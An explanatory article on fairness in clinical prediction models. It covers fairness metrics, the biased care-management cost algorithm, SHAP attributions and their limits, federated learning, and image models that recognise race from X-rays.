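# Explainable AI and federated learning as tools for fairness in clinical models

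## Unfairness in clinical models and the two proposed remedies

A clinical model is a trained program that predicts a diagnosis, a risk or a treatment need from patient data. Some models estimate the chance of pneumonia from chest X-rays. Others use insurance claims to rank patients by how much care they are likely to need next year. Developers train such a model on the records of past patients. Each record pairs inputs, such as age, blood tests or an image, with a label, which is the answer the model should produce. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are close to the labels.

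Good average performance can hide poor performance for a particular group, such as patients of one race, sex, age band or insurance type. Healthcare in Europe reported on a team that tested four standard models for reading cancer slides on a collection spanning 20 cancer types. All four gave less accurate diagnoses for some groups by race, gender or age. *One Size Fits None* (2025) describes similar gaps between groups in several medical prediction tasks and attributes them to noisy, incomplete and imbalanced data. It argues that hospitals need to check a model's performance for each group before using it in clinical work.

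Researchers often propose two remedies for unfairness in clinical models. Explanation methods show what a model relies on, so that people can spot unfair reasoning and correct it. Federated learning trains one model across many hospitals without pooling their records, so that a group with few patients in one hospital can benefit from data held in others. Each remedy works only if several assumptions hold, and whether they do depends on what "unfair" means and where the unfairness comes from.

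### Measuring a gap

Suppose a model flags patients for a follow-up test, and the disease affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B (invented figures).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 500 |
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Ill patients flagged | 160 | 30 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 45 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
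| Share of all patients flagged | 24% | 15% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 67% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 87% |

The true positive rate is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags. A fairness gap is the difference between groups in a stated measure of performance, so its size depends on the measure. This model has a gap of 20 percentage points in the true positive rate and none in the false positive rate. A hospital that compared only accuracy would see a gap of one point, even though the model misses 40% of the ill patients in group B and 20% of those in group A.

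Equalized odds requires both error rates to match across groups:

P(flagged | ill, group A) = P(flagged | ill, group B)

P(flagged | healthy, group A) = P(flagged | healthy, group B)

The model satisfies the second equation and fails the first. Demographic parity drops the true state of the patient and compares only how often the model flags anyone:

P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

Here the shares are 24% and 15%, so the model fails this requirement too. In medicine, that failure often matters little. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of kidney failure. If the condition is more common among the Black patients who reach a hospital, equal flagging rates could reduce how many of them the model identifies.

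Calibration within groups concerns what a prediction means once a doctor has it. If a model gives patients a risk score r, then a fraction r of the patients with that score should turn out to be ill, whichever group they belong to:

P(ill | score r, group A) = P(ill | score r, group B) = r

With a yes-or-no flag, the nearest equivalent is the share of flagged patients who are ill, 67% against 40%. Worst-group performance is the lowest value that any group gets, here a true positive rate of 60%. It is a useful check on the gap because a developer could close the gap by making the model worse for group A, until it found 60% of ill patients in both groups, without helping anyone in group B. Chen and colleagues cite assessments in several healthcare applications where forcing the measures to match lowered performance for every group.

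These requirements conflict when disease rates differ. If the model had group A's error rates in group B as well, it would flag 40 ill and 45 healthy patients there, and equalized odds would hold. But because a smaller share of group B is ill, only 47% of its flagged patients would be ill, compared with 67% in group A, and the shares flagged would still differ (17% against 24%). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved the general version for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A score can be calibrated within each group and have the same average across groups for ill patients and for healthy patients only if the groups have the same disease rate or the predictions are perfect.

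So someone has to choose a fairness measure, and the choice depends on what happens after the model flags a patient. A missed pneumonia delays treatment, but the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope points out that false alarms also lead to extra imaging, antibiotics, admissions and anxiety. Liu, Ning and colleagues reviewed 467 studies in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (2025) and found that 435 compared groups. Of those, 346 used error rates or similar performance measures and 134 used measures of the demographic parity type, with some using both. The characteristics considered most often were race or ethnicity (56% of all the studies) and sex or gender (52%), compared with 30% for age. All the studies were retrospective, so researchers know much less about gaps in working clinics than about gaps in old datasets.

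Neither error rates nor calibration can reveal bias in the label, because both are calculated as if the label were true. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) observes that a model can satisfy either requirement and still preserve all of that bias.

### Where the gaps come from

The simplest source of unfairness is having too few patients from a group in the training data. Chen and colleagues compare two collections of lung cancer data. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American archive of tumour samples, has 528 patients with lung adenocarcinoma, of whom eight reported being Asian. Three of the eight (37.5%) had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which doctors use to choose a class of drugs. One more or one fewer patient with the mutation would shift that figure by over 12 points. PIONEER, a study that enrolled 1,482 Asian patients, found the mutation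 in 51.4%. A model that learned to predict the mutation from the American archive might therefore underestimate it in Asian patients and steer them away from the right drug. Developers can give rare patients extra weight in training, but this adds no new patients, and Chen and colleagues doubt that it helps when the group is so small.

A label that measures the wrong thing is a different problem, because adding more records with the same label repeats the error. Inputs can have a similar fault. Liver specialists rank transplant candidates with a score called MELD, which uses creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Liu and colleagues explain that women typically have less creatinine than men, but the score applies the same standard to both sexes, so it underestimates kidney problems in women and lowers their chance of a transplant.

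Proxies and shortcuts can also make a model unfair. A proxy is an input that carries information about group membership, as a postcode does for race. Because of proxies, deleting race from a model's inputs does not remove all information about race. A shortcut is a signal that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. The same signal can be both. In the Cancer Genome Atlas, slides from the University of Chicago differ in stain intensity, and Chicago was also the only contributing site with a higher proportion of patients of African ancestry. Stain intensity is therefore a proxy for ancestry. If outcomes at Chicago also differ from those elsewhere, it becomes a shortcut as well, and a model may base its predictions on the stain instead of the tissue. Developers may not notice, because the predictions look good on data from the same laboratories. According to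 ICT&health, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have built a tool that searches medical datasets for such misleading correlations.

The Chicago slides also show why it matters where data come from. Hospitals, or "sites" in the language of joint training, differ in at least four ways that affect fairness:

- Patient mix. The first models to match clinicians at finding cancer in lymph nodes learned from, and faced their tests on, slides from the Netherlands alone, so their developers could say little about how they would do on a more varied population.
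- Disease rate. The two groups in the table could just as well be two hospitals. A model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% at both would raise flags that are right 67% of the time at one and 47% at the other.
- Labelling practice. Hospitals use different versions of the international disease codes, and clinicians disagree about the same image. When American hospitals moved from the ninth version of the codes to the tenth, recorded inpatient stays related to opioids jumped.
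- Equipment. Scanners, stains and X-ray doses all alter an image without any change in the patient.

Chen and colleagues, the source of these examples, attribute much of the unfairness in medical AI to such mismatches between the data a model learned from and the patients it is used on. The patients at a single hospital can also change over time. The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital model, went out of use in April 2020 after COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients. Racial categories also vary from place to place, since hospitals record race in more or less detail and the same person may be counted as belonging to different races in different countries.

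### The algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case of an unfair clinical model involves a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to pick patients for care-management programmes. Its unfairness did not come from scarce data or odd equipment. The programmes offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, and health systems use algorithms to allocate places because they are expensive. By industry estimates, such algorithms score roughly 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores, label and later health records for one widely used algorithm, access that outside researchers rarely get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

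The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of insurance claims (age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race). The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer ranking by swapping healthier White patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. Under this ranking, the Black share of automatically identified patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

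The disparity came from the algorithm's label, the next year's medical costs, which was chosen on the reasonable-sounding theory that sicker people cost more. The cost predictions themselves showed little racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They point to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and time off work, and to discrimination and mistrust in Black patients' dealings with the health system. Because Black patients received less care, their costs were lower, and the algorithm scored them as needing less help than equally sick White patients.

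An experiment on the same data confirms this. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, all without using race, and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. Changing the label made cost prediction modestly less accurate. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

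Human review did little to help. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

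This is a severe test for any proposed remedy, because a developer who checked calibration against the algorithm's original label would have judged the algorithm acceptable.

### The case for explanations

Many clinical models are too complicated to interpret directly. An explanation method produces a simpler account of how such a model reached its output. The most common form is an attribution, which measures how much an input contributed to a prediction. For a patient with a high predicted risk of sepsis, low blood pressure might have a large contribution and age a small one. SHAP, the most used method, divides a prediction among the inputs so that the shares sum to the whole. For images, a saliency map shows the attributions as a heat map over the pixels. A radiologist can use it to check whether the model's output depended on the lung or on something in the corner of the image.

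Explainability is often linked to fairness. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, lists fairness among the main benefits of explanations because they can uncover bias. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey of published AI principles in which 26 of the 28 documents that addressed explainability also addressed fairness. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) gives the clearest reasoning, which is that developers must identify bias before they can correct it, and explanations let them identify it. In its example, from criminal justice, an attribution method called LIME showed that models predicting reoffending by young people relied heavily on static variables (fixed facts about the person).

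Spelled out, the case for explanations has four premises:

1. The explanation truthfully reports what the model relies on.
2. That reliance shows whether the model treats patients unfairly.
3. People who see the explanation recognise the problem.
4. Recognising it leads to a fix that narrows the gap.

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, sorted claims about these benefits from 175 articles into seven types and judged many of them vague or poorly matched to what the methods can do. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that explanations produced after the fact by someone who can query a model but not look inside it cannot reliably certify that the model is fair.

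The cost algorithm challenges the second premise most. A perfectly accurate attribution might have shown that the algorithm relied on past spending, diagnoses and medications, which are sensible predictors of cost. Race would not have been on the list. A comparison with information from outside the model, the patients' actual illnesses, exposed the bias. The premise can also mislead in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model which predicts gene mutations from tumour slides might serve Asian patients better if it used ancestry. If so, an auditor who treated any reliance on ancestry as a fault would remove something that helps those patients.

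### The case for federation

Hospitals hold sensitive records that they often cannot share, and a single hospital may have few patients from some groups. Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together while each keeps its records on site. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the parameters to a server, which combines them into one model and sends it back for another round. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the standard method, the server takes an average weighted by each site's number of records. The two baselines for comparison are local-only training, in which each site works alone, and pooled training, in which all the records are held in one place.

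Chen and colleagues set out the hope for fairness. A model developed on larger and more diverse populations should do less harm to groups that any one hospital's data under-represent, and the parties need not settle the legal and technical problems of moving records first. The case for federation also has four premises:

1. The gap comes from too little data on some groups.
2. Other sites hold that data.
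3. Averaging passes on the benefit without spreading bias.
4. A model that is fair over the network is fair at each site and at new ones.

The first two premises look strong for the lung cancer example because the American archive had eight Asian patients and PIONEER had 1,482. The first premise is false for the cost algorithm. Its developers had already trained it on national data, and the bias appeared again in the manufacturer's data on 3.7 million patients. If a hundred hospitals had jointly trained a federated model with cost as the label, it would most likely have predicted cost better but been just as unfair to Black patients.

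Chen and colleagues have doubts about the third premise. They consider what would happen if the hospitals behind the Cancer Genome Atlas's breast cancer slides trained a model together. Most of the updates would come from sites where most patients are of European ancestry, and only one from a site where most are of African ancestry. If updates were weighted by the number of records, that site's influence would depend on its size, regardless of how much its patients stood to gain. Local faults, such as a distinctive stain or careless labelling, would also remain in the data each site uses to compute its update.

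The fourth premise involves both a global and a local fairness gap. The global gap is measured over the patients of all sites together, and the local gap over the patients of one site. Because a patient attends one hospital, the local gap is the one that affects her care, and a small global gap should reassure her only if it implies a small gap at that hospital.

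## Measuring how much a prediction depends on race, sex or their proxies

The first two premises of the case for explanations are that an attribution accurately shows how much a model relies on an input, and that this reliance reveals unfairness. Whether they hold depends largely on how SHAP calculates attributions, using a method from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's earnings among players who contribute unequally. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the earnings.

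Let v(S) be the model's average output when it has only the inputs in a set S. If the full set N contains n inputs, the attribution of input i is

φ(i) = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in output when input i joins the inputs in S. The first is a weight that makes φ(i) the average of those changes over every possible order of adding the inputs one by one. The order matters because inputs can contain overlapping information. A patient's waist measurement adds little once the model has her weight, but would add a lot if it came first. The attributions sum to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

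### Two versions of SHAP

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. The independent version (also called marginal or interventional) draws those values from the whole dataset, regardless of the patient's other inputs. The conditional version (also called observational) draws them only from patients who match this one on the inputs that are not missing. The two versions agree only when the inputs are statistically independent of one another (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), and race and postcode usually are not independent.

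Suppose a model outputs z, which is 1 for patients with postcodes in one half of a city and 0 for those in the other. The model ignores r, the patient's recorded race, also coded 0 or 1. Half the patients have r = 1, half have z = 1, and r and z are equal for 90% of patients. For a patient with r = z = 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average for all patients. That 0.5 is the amount to divide between race and postcode.

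| | Independent version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Average output with no inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With race only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| With postcode only | 1 | 1 |
| With both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution to race** | **0** | **0.2** |
| **Attribution to postcode** | **0.5** | **0.3** |

The versions differ only in the row for race. The independent version combines this patient's race with random postcodes, half of which are 1. The conditional version takes postcodes from patients of the same race, and 90% of those are 1, so revealing race first raises the average output by 0.4. Revealing race after the postcode adds nothing, so the mean of the two effects is 0.2.

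An auditor who relied only on the independent figures would correctly conclude that the model does not use race, but she would clear a model that sorts patients by race with 90% accuracy. The conditional figures would correctly show her that the predictions are associated with race among these patients, but she might then ask the developer to delete race from a model that does not use it. The conditional figures also barely distinguish this model from one that outputs r and ignores postcode, which would have attributions of 0.3 for race and 0.2 for postcode.

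The calculation would be the same if z were a kidney disease that really is more common in one group, instead of a postcode. Race would still get 0.2, even though the model would be doing what a doctor would want. The conditional attribution reflects any association between the output and race, so it is closer to demographic parity than to equal error rates.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same difference in real records. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people in an American health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The independent version gave no credit to body mass index, which was not an input, but the conditional version gave it some because it correlates with the inputs the model does use. They argue that neither version is right in general. In a test on loan applications,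 changing the inputs that the independent version ranked highest cut an applicant's predicted risk of default far more than changing those the conditional version ranked highest. In a simulated search for the genes behind a drug response, the conditional version recovered more of the true genes. Another weakness of the independent version is that it runs the model on combinations of inputs that no real person has.

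Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest the conditional version for finding hidden reliance on an excluded characteristic, but they concede that checking for correlations would also find the proxies. This seems important because an auditor who wants to know whether postcode stands in for race can compare the two columns without any explanation method.

### Dividing a fairness gap among inputs

*Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) extends Shapley attribution from one patient's prediction to a fairness gap between groups. It redefines v(S) as the gap when the model has only the inputs in S. Shapley's formula then divides the gap among the inputs, and their shares add up to the whole gap.

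In an invented example, a model uses a blood marker and the number of past clinic visits, and its true positive rate differs by 20 percentage points between two groups. With neither input, the model treats everyone alike and the gap is 0. The gap is 5 points with real marker values and randomly drawn visit counts, and 11 points with real visit counts and random marker values. Each input's share is the average of what it adds to the gap on its own and what it adds when the other input is already included. This gives ½ × [5 + (20 − 11)] = 7 points for the marker and ½ × [11 + (20 − 5)] = 13 points for past visits. A developer would look at visits first, and might find that one group sees doctors less often for the same illness.

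The sum of the attributions across all features is harder to disguise than the attribution to any one feature. Begley and colleagues trained a model on American census data to predict who earns over $50,000, and measured a demographic parity gap of 0.193 between men and women. They then retrained it with a penalty on the influence of sex. The attribution to sex fell to zero, but the gap only fell to 0.184, and the two models agreed on more than 98% of test cases. The attribution had shifted to marital status and family relationship, so someone who checked only the attribution to sex would have missed the remaining gap.

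Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, calculate each input's contribution separately for each group and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Using census data of the same kind, they found with most of their methods that age and weekly hours worked against women and marital status against men. Separate figures are useful for repairing a model because they show who would be affected by reducing an input's role. If the input helps one group and hurts the other, reducing its role helps the group it hurt. But if it raises the rate of favourable decisions in both groups, and more in one, reducing its role narrows the gap by making both worse off. In a clinic, that would mean missing more ill patients in every group.

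Neither method shows what will happen if a developer removes an input. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) argues that dividing a disparity among inputs ignores causal links between them. If poverty causes missed visits and the model uses both, the formula divides the disparity between them without regard to which caused which. Deleting missed visits from the model above would not necessarily remove 13 points, because a retrained model could recover much of the same information from income, just as the census model recovered sex from marital status.

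### How clinical studies use attributions

Liu and colleagues reviewed 467 studies of clinical fairness and found 41 that used explanation methods, 32 of them to trace how bias arises. Some checked whether race or sex was among the largest contributors to a prediction. Others looked for other inputs that contributed to a gap between groups, or compared the importance of inputs between groups. Common methods included SHAP and Grad-CAM, which produces saliency maps.

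Attributions often supplement a direct comparison of groups. *Literature-informed ensemble machine learning for three-year diabetic kidney disease risk prediction* first set numerical limits on how far the model's accuracy and calibration could differ between groups, then used SHAP to look for possible sources of bias.

A Dutch study, *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, traces a model's errors to its inputs. Its researchers trained the model on 84,654 patients, 16% of them with a non-Western migration background, to predict hospitalisation from 32 groups of diagnoses. It missed 34.9% of the non-Western patients who went to hospital and 33.3% of the Dutch patients who did. The researchers analysed these errors with Cohort Shapley, a variant of SHAP that relies only on combinations of inputs that occur in real patients. One diagnosis group stood out as a contributor to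 the disparity in missed patients, though it contributed less to the model's errors overall. Ordinary SHAP values would not have given this useful lead, because they explain predictions whether or not they are correct. However, the disparity was small, at 1.6 percentage points.

*Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* uses SHAP values in a more doubtful way. It averages the size of each top input's SHAP values within each racial and ethnic group and reports few significant differences between groups. High values of an input also pushed the prediction in the same direction in every group. The paper takes these results as reinforcing the fairness of the model's predictions.

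A counterexample in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows why that inference fails. In clinical terms, suppose a risk score equals A minus B, where A and B are findings coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. Every patient in one group has both findings or neither, and every patient in a second group of equal size has exactly one. In each group, half the patients have A, and half have B, counting those who have both. SHAP therefore gives each finding an attribution of +0.5 or −0.5 equally often in both groups, and both checks from the Alzheimer's study would find no difference. Yet the score is always 0 in the first group and either 1 or −1 in the second. A hospital that flags patients with a score of 1 would flag half of the second group and nobody in the first.

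*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) proposes a stricter test, which trains a second model to guess a person's group from all the attributions at once. If the second model guesses better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, explains that the test is motivated by the possibility that a model favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, so that the flagging rates are equal but the reasoning differs. The test would catch the example with A and B, provided the second model can consider the two attributions jointly. In medicine, though, it would also detect a difference whenever one group has more of a disease, because ill patients have different attributions from healthy ones.

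### Models that use race and models that ignore it

The second premise is that reliance on race indicates unfairness. Several studies have compared versions of a clinical model with and without race, and their results conflict.

*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* tested the removal of race and ethnicity from a model that guides how often women are screened. The original model predicted the right number of advanced cancers among Black women. Without race and ethnicity, it predicted 61 for every 100 that occurred among Black women and overestimated the risk for Asian women by 28%. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) likewise found, in 4,230 patients, that including race improved accuracy for minority patients and several fairness measures.

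In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, adding race to a model for emergency departments left overall accuracy at 76.75% but lowered the true positive rate for Black and Hispanic patients by about 10 percentage points each.

| Black patients with the outcome whom the model picked out | Race included | Race left out |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced breast cancer, rated at intermediate or high risk | 75.3% | 47.5% |
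| Admission from the emergency department | 43.2% | 53.5% |

The same mechanism probably explains both rows. Adding race as an input moves each group's scores towards that group's recorded rate of the outcome. Black women had more advanced breast cancer than the other inputs could explain, so adding race raised their scores. In the emergency data, the published accuracy figures imply that hospitals admitted about 43% of White patients and 28% of Black patients, so adding race lowered Black patients' scores and pushed some below the threshold.

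Whether the lower scores were unfair depends on why the admission rates differed. Black patients may have arrived with milder problems, or doctors may have admitted them less readily than equally ill patients of other races. An attribution to race is useful for showing the direction of the effect, but it cannot distinguish these explanations. Judging fairness also requires evidence about how ill the patients were.

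That evidence went against using race in the old formula for estimating kidney function. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* reports that the formula's race correction wrongly gave Black patients higher estimates of kidney function, which can delay referral to a specialist and transplantation. A national task force led the removal of the correction.

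Whether heart disease models should include race is still disputed. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations omit it, partly to avoid implying that race is a biological cause, and offer a postcode-based deprivation index as an option. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* includes race in its model. In its cohort, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years, and omitting race would have understated an average Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points. An auditor who treated any attribution to race as a fault would have been right about the kidney formula but wrong about the breast cancer model.

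### Why attributions do not expose a wrong label

In both versions of SHAP, v(S) is an average of the model's outputs, and the formula doesn't include the label. If someone replaced the labels in the dataset with a perfect record of every patient's medical need, without retraining the model, the attributions would stay the same.

Dividing a gap in the true positive rate among a model's inputs does take the label into account, because the label determines who counts as ill. But the dataset's label may be a poor measure of illness. The care-management algorithm's label was cost, and the gaps in predicting cost were small, so an auditor would have had little to divide.

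### Correlated inputs and the luck of training

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows that attributions that are correct for the model can still mislead when two inputs carry nearly the same information.

Many clinical models for tabular data use gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the ones before. If postcode and income are strongly correlated and equally useful, the random seed used in training determines which one the first tree splits on. That split removes most of their shared information from the errors that later trees correct, so the input used first ends up with more credit. In the idealised case, the ratio of its credit to the other's is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9, it gets about five times as much. Another seed could give an almost equally accurate model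 with the ranking reversed.

When two inputs are strongly correlated and have similar true importance, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it always puts one above the other. Caraker and colleagues use this impossibility result, which has been checked by computer, to derive a theorem about fairness audits. If one of the inputs is a proxy and the other is an ordinary input, an audit of a single trained model flags the proxy with probability one half, apart from a small error term. Two auditors who each trained a model on the same data would therefore reach opposite conclusions half the time. Switching to the conditional version of the importance measure does not help if the two inputs have equal causal effects and equivalent causal positions.

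In simulations with a correlation of 0.7, reversals disappeared once the true effects of the two inputs differed by 0.2, for example 1.1 against 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, the paper's simulations gave conflicting results. Reversals persisted in one set until the effects differed by 1.0, but stopped in another at 0.2. Reversals therefore affect similar inputs, but it is not clear how similar the inputs have to be. Such inputs do seem common, since Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets.

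One remedy for unstable attribution rankings is to train many models with different seeds and average their attributions. Five models are enough for a rough test of whether a ranking is stable, and with 25 or more the rate of reversals falls below 1%. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), averaging raised the stability of rankings on a breast cancer dataset from 0.339 to 0.925, on a scale where 1 means repeated runs give identical rankings. On housing data, where rankings were already stable, it made almost no difference (0.97 to 0.98).

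Averaging attributions across models gives nearly interchangeable inputs about equal credit, which is accurate, but the method has two drawbacks. Training 25 models is easy for a table of blood tests but takes a lot of computation for a large image model. And if a hospital uses only one of the 25, the averaged attribution describes the whole collection rather than the model that made a patient's prediction. A fairness gap is less affected by this problem. If two models give nearly the same predictions to the same patients, their true positive rates in each group will also be nearly the same, even if the models credit different inputs.

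### Deliberate concealment

A developer may also want an audit to miss discrimination. LIME, the attribution method from the criminal justice example, fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around one case. Both LIME and SHAP query the model on artificial cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated on realistic cases while the explanations pointed to harmless variables.

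More recent work tries to protect the audit by measuring group differences directly. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes a method that lets an auditor choose which cases to submit to a model and compare its answers across groups. The method also identifies the kinds of cases where the disparity is largest, which is part of what people want from an explanation. It still works if the model's owner falsifies some answers to hide a disparity, as long as the chance of a false answer stays below one half. The auditor may need more queries in that case.

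The guarantee covers demographic parity (differences in average predictions) but not missed diagnoses. A hospital auditing a model it already uses has a simpler defence, which is to compare the flags that real patients received with what later happened to them. Those records will show if the model missed ill patients in one group, even if the vendor made its explanation misleading.

### Explanations that fit some groups worse

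Explanations can also be unintentionally less accurate for some patients. Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, examined data from healthcare, finance, college admissions and criminal justice. They measured fidelity, which is how closely the simple model used for an explanation reproduces the complicated model's behaviour, and found that it differed significantly between groups. If the simple model agrees with the real one for 95% of men and 85% of women, a larger share of women will get an explanation that does not match how the real model made its prediction. Training the simple models to do better on the worst-served group narrowed the difference in some settings but not in all. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, found such differences more likely when the underlying model was complex and highly non-linear.

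*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* traces unequal explanations to sparse data on a group, a mismatch between the explanation method and the model, and differences in what people can do with the explanation they receive. Equal attributions are therefore not enough for fairness if one group is less able to understand or act on them.

The choice of comparison group can cause a similar problem even when SHAP is exact. For a linear model, the independent version of SHAP calculates each input's attribution by multiplying its coefficient by the difference between the patient's value and the average. Suppose the average creatinine is 1.0 across all patients and 0.8 among women (invented figures). A woman with a value of 1.0 gets an attribution of zero for creatinine, so a doctor reading the attributions would see nothing unusual about her kidneys, even though her creatinine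 is raised compared with other women's.

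## Whether explanations reveal demographic shortcuts in images and text

Attributions for tabular patient data identify named variables, such as creatinine or postcode, but attributions for an X-ray identify only pixels. A single pixel means little, and the signs that distinguish one group of patients from another may extend over thousands of them. An auditor who suspects that an image model relies on race therefore needs a method that turns pixels into something a person can judge.

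### Saliency maps, concept tests and counterfactual images

A gradient saliency map shows where in an image the model is sensitive to small changes. Let F(x) be the model's score for a diagnosis on image x. For each pixel j, a program calculates how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, ignoring the direction of the change:

M(j) = |∂F(x) / ∂x(j)|

Plotting these values over the X-ray gives the heat map. Because a slope only describes small changes, the map can miss an important feature. If a hospital's tag in the corner has already pushed the score close to its maximum, making the tag slightly fainter barely changes the score, and the map shows little there. Some variants try to correct this kind of problem. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds up the slopes as the image gradually brightens from black to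 the original.

A concept test measures whether something a person can name affects the model's score. In the best-known version, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), an auditor collects some images that contain the concept, such as a hospital tag, and some that do not. She runs both sets through the model and records the activations, which are the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and its weights give a direction v that stands for "more tag". For an image with activations h, the auditor then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the score:

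S = ∇F(h) · v

The TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which S is positive. If the score is far higher for tags than for randomly chosen sets of images, tags push the model towards that diagnosis. The method can only detect the influence of concepts that researchers choose to test.

A counterfactual image is a real image, such as an X-ray, that an image generator has altered as little as possible to change the model's prediction. A physician compares it with the original. If the lungs look clearer, the model is probably using medical evidence, but if the lungs look the same and the tag has disappeared, it is probably using a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) describes generators that edit only a marked area. A researcher who suspects that a model relies on pacemakers could use one to erase a pacemaker and see whether the score falls. Unlike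 a heat map, a counterfactual can show a change in overall contrast or texture. But if most of the patients with pacemakers in the generator's training images had large hearts, the generator might also shrink the heart when it erases the pacemaker.

### Models that recognise race in X-rays

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) found in *Reading Race* that standard image models can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists normally cannot do. They trained models on three American collections, each with more than 220,000 chest X-rays, to predict patients' self-reported race. The table gives the results for Black patients as AUCs. An AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

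| Information available to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the collection used in training | 0.95–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest pixels dimmed to hide bone density | 0.94–0.96 |
| Features from a model trained only to find disease | 0.86 |
| The patient's disease labels, without the image | 0.57–0.61 |
| Body mass index, without the image | 0.55 |

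The last two rows rule out the most obvious explanations, that the models were recognising differences in body size or in which diseases patients had. Among X-rays that showed no disease, the AUC was still 0.94. The journal version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), reports a similar result for mammograms. Breast density and age together predicted race with an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the images.

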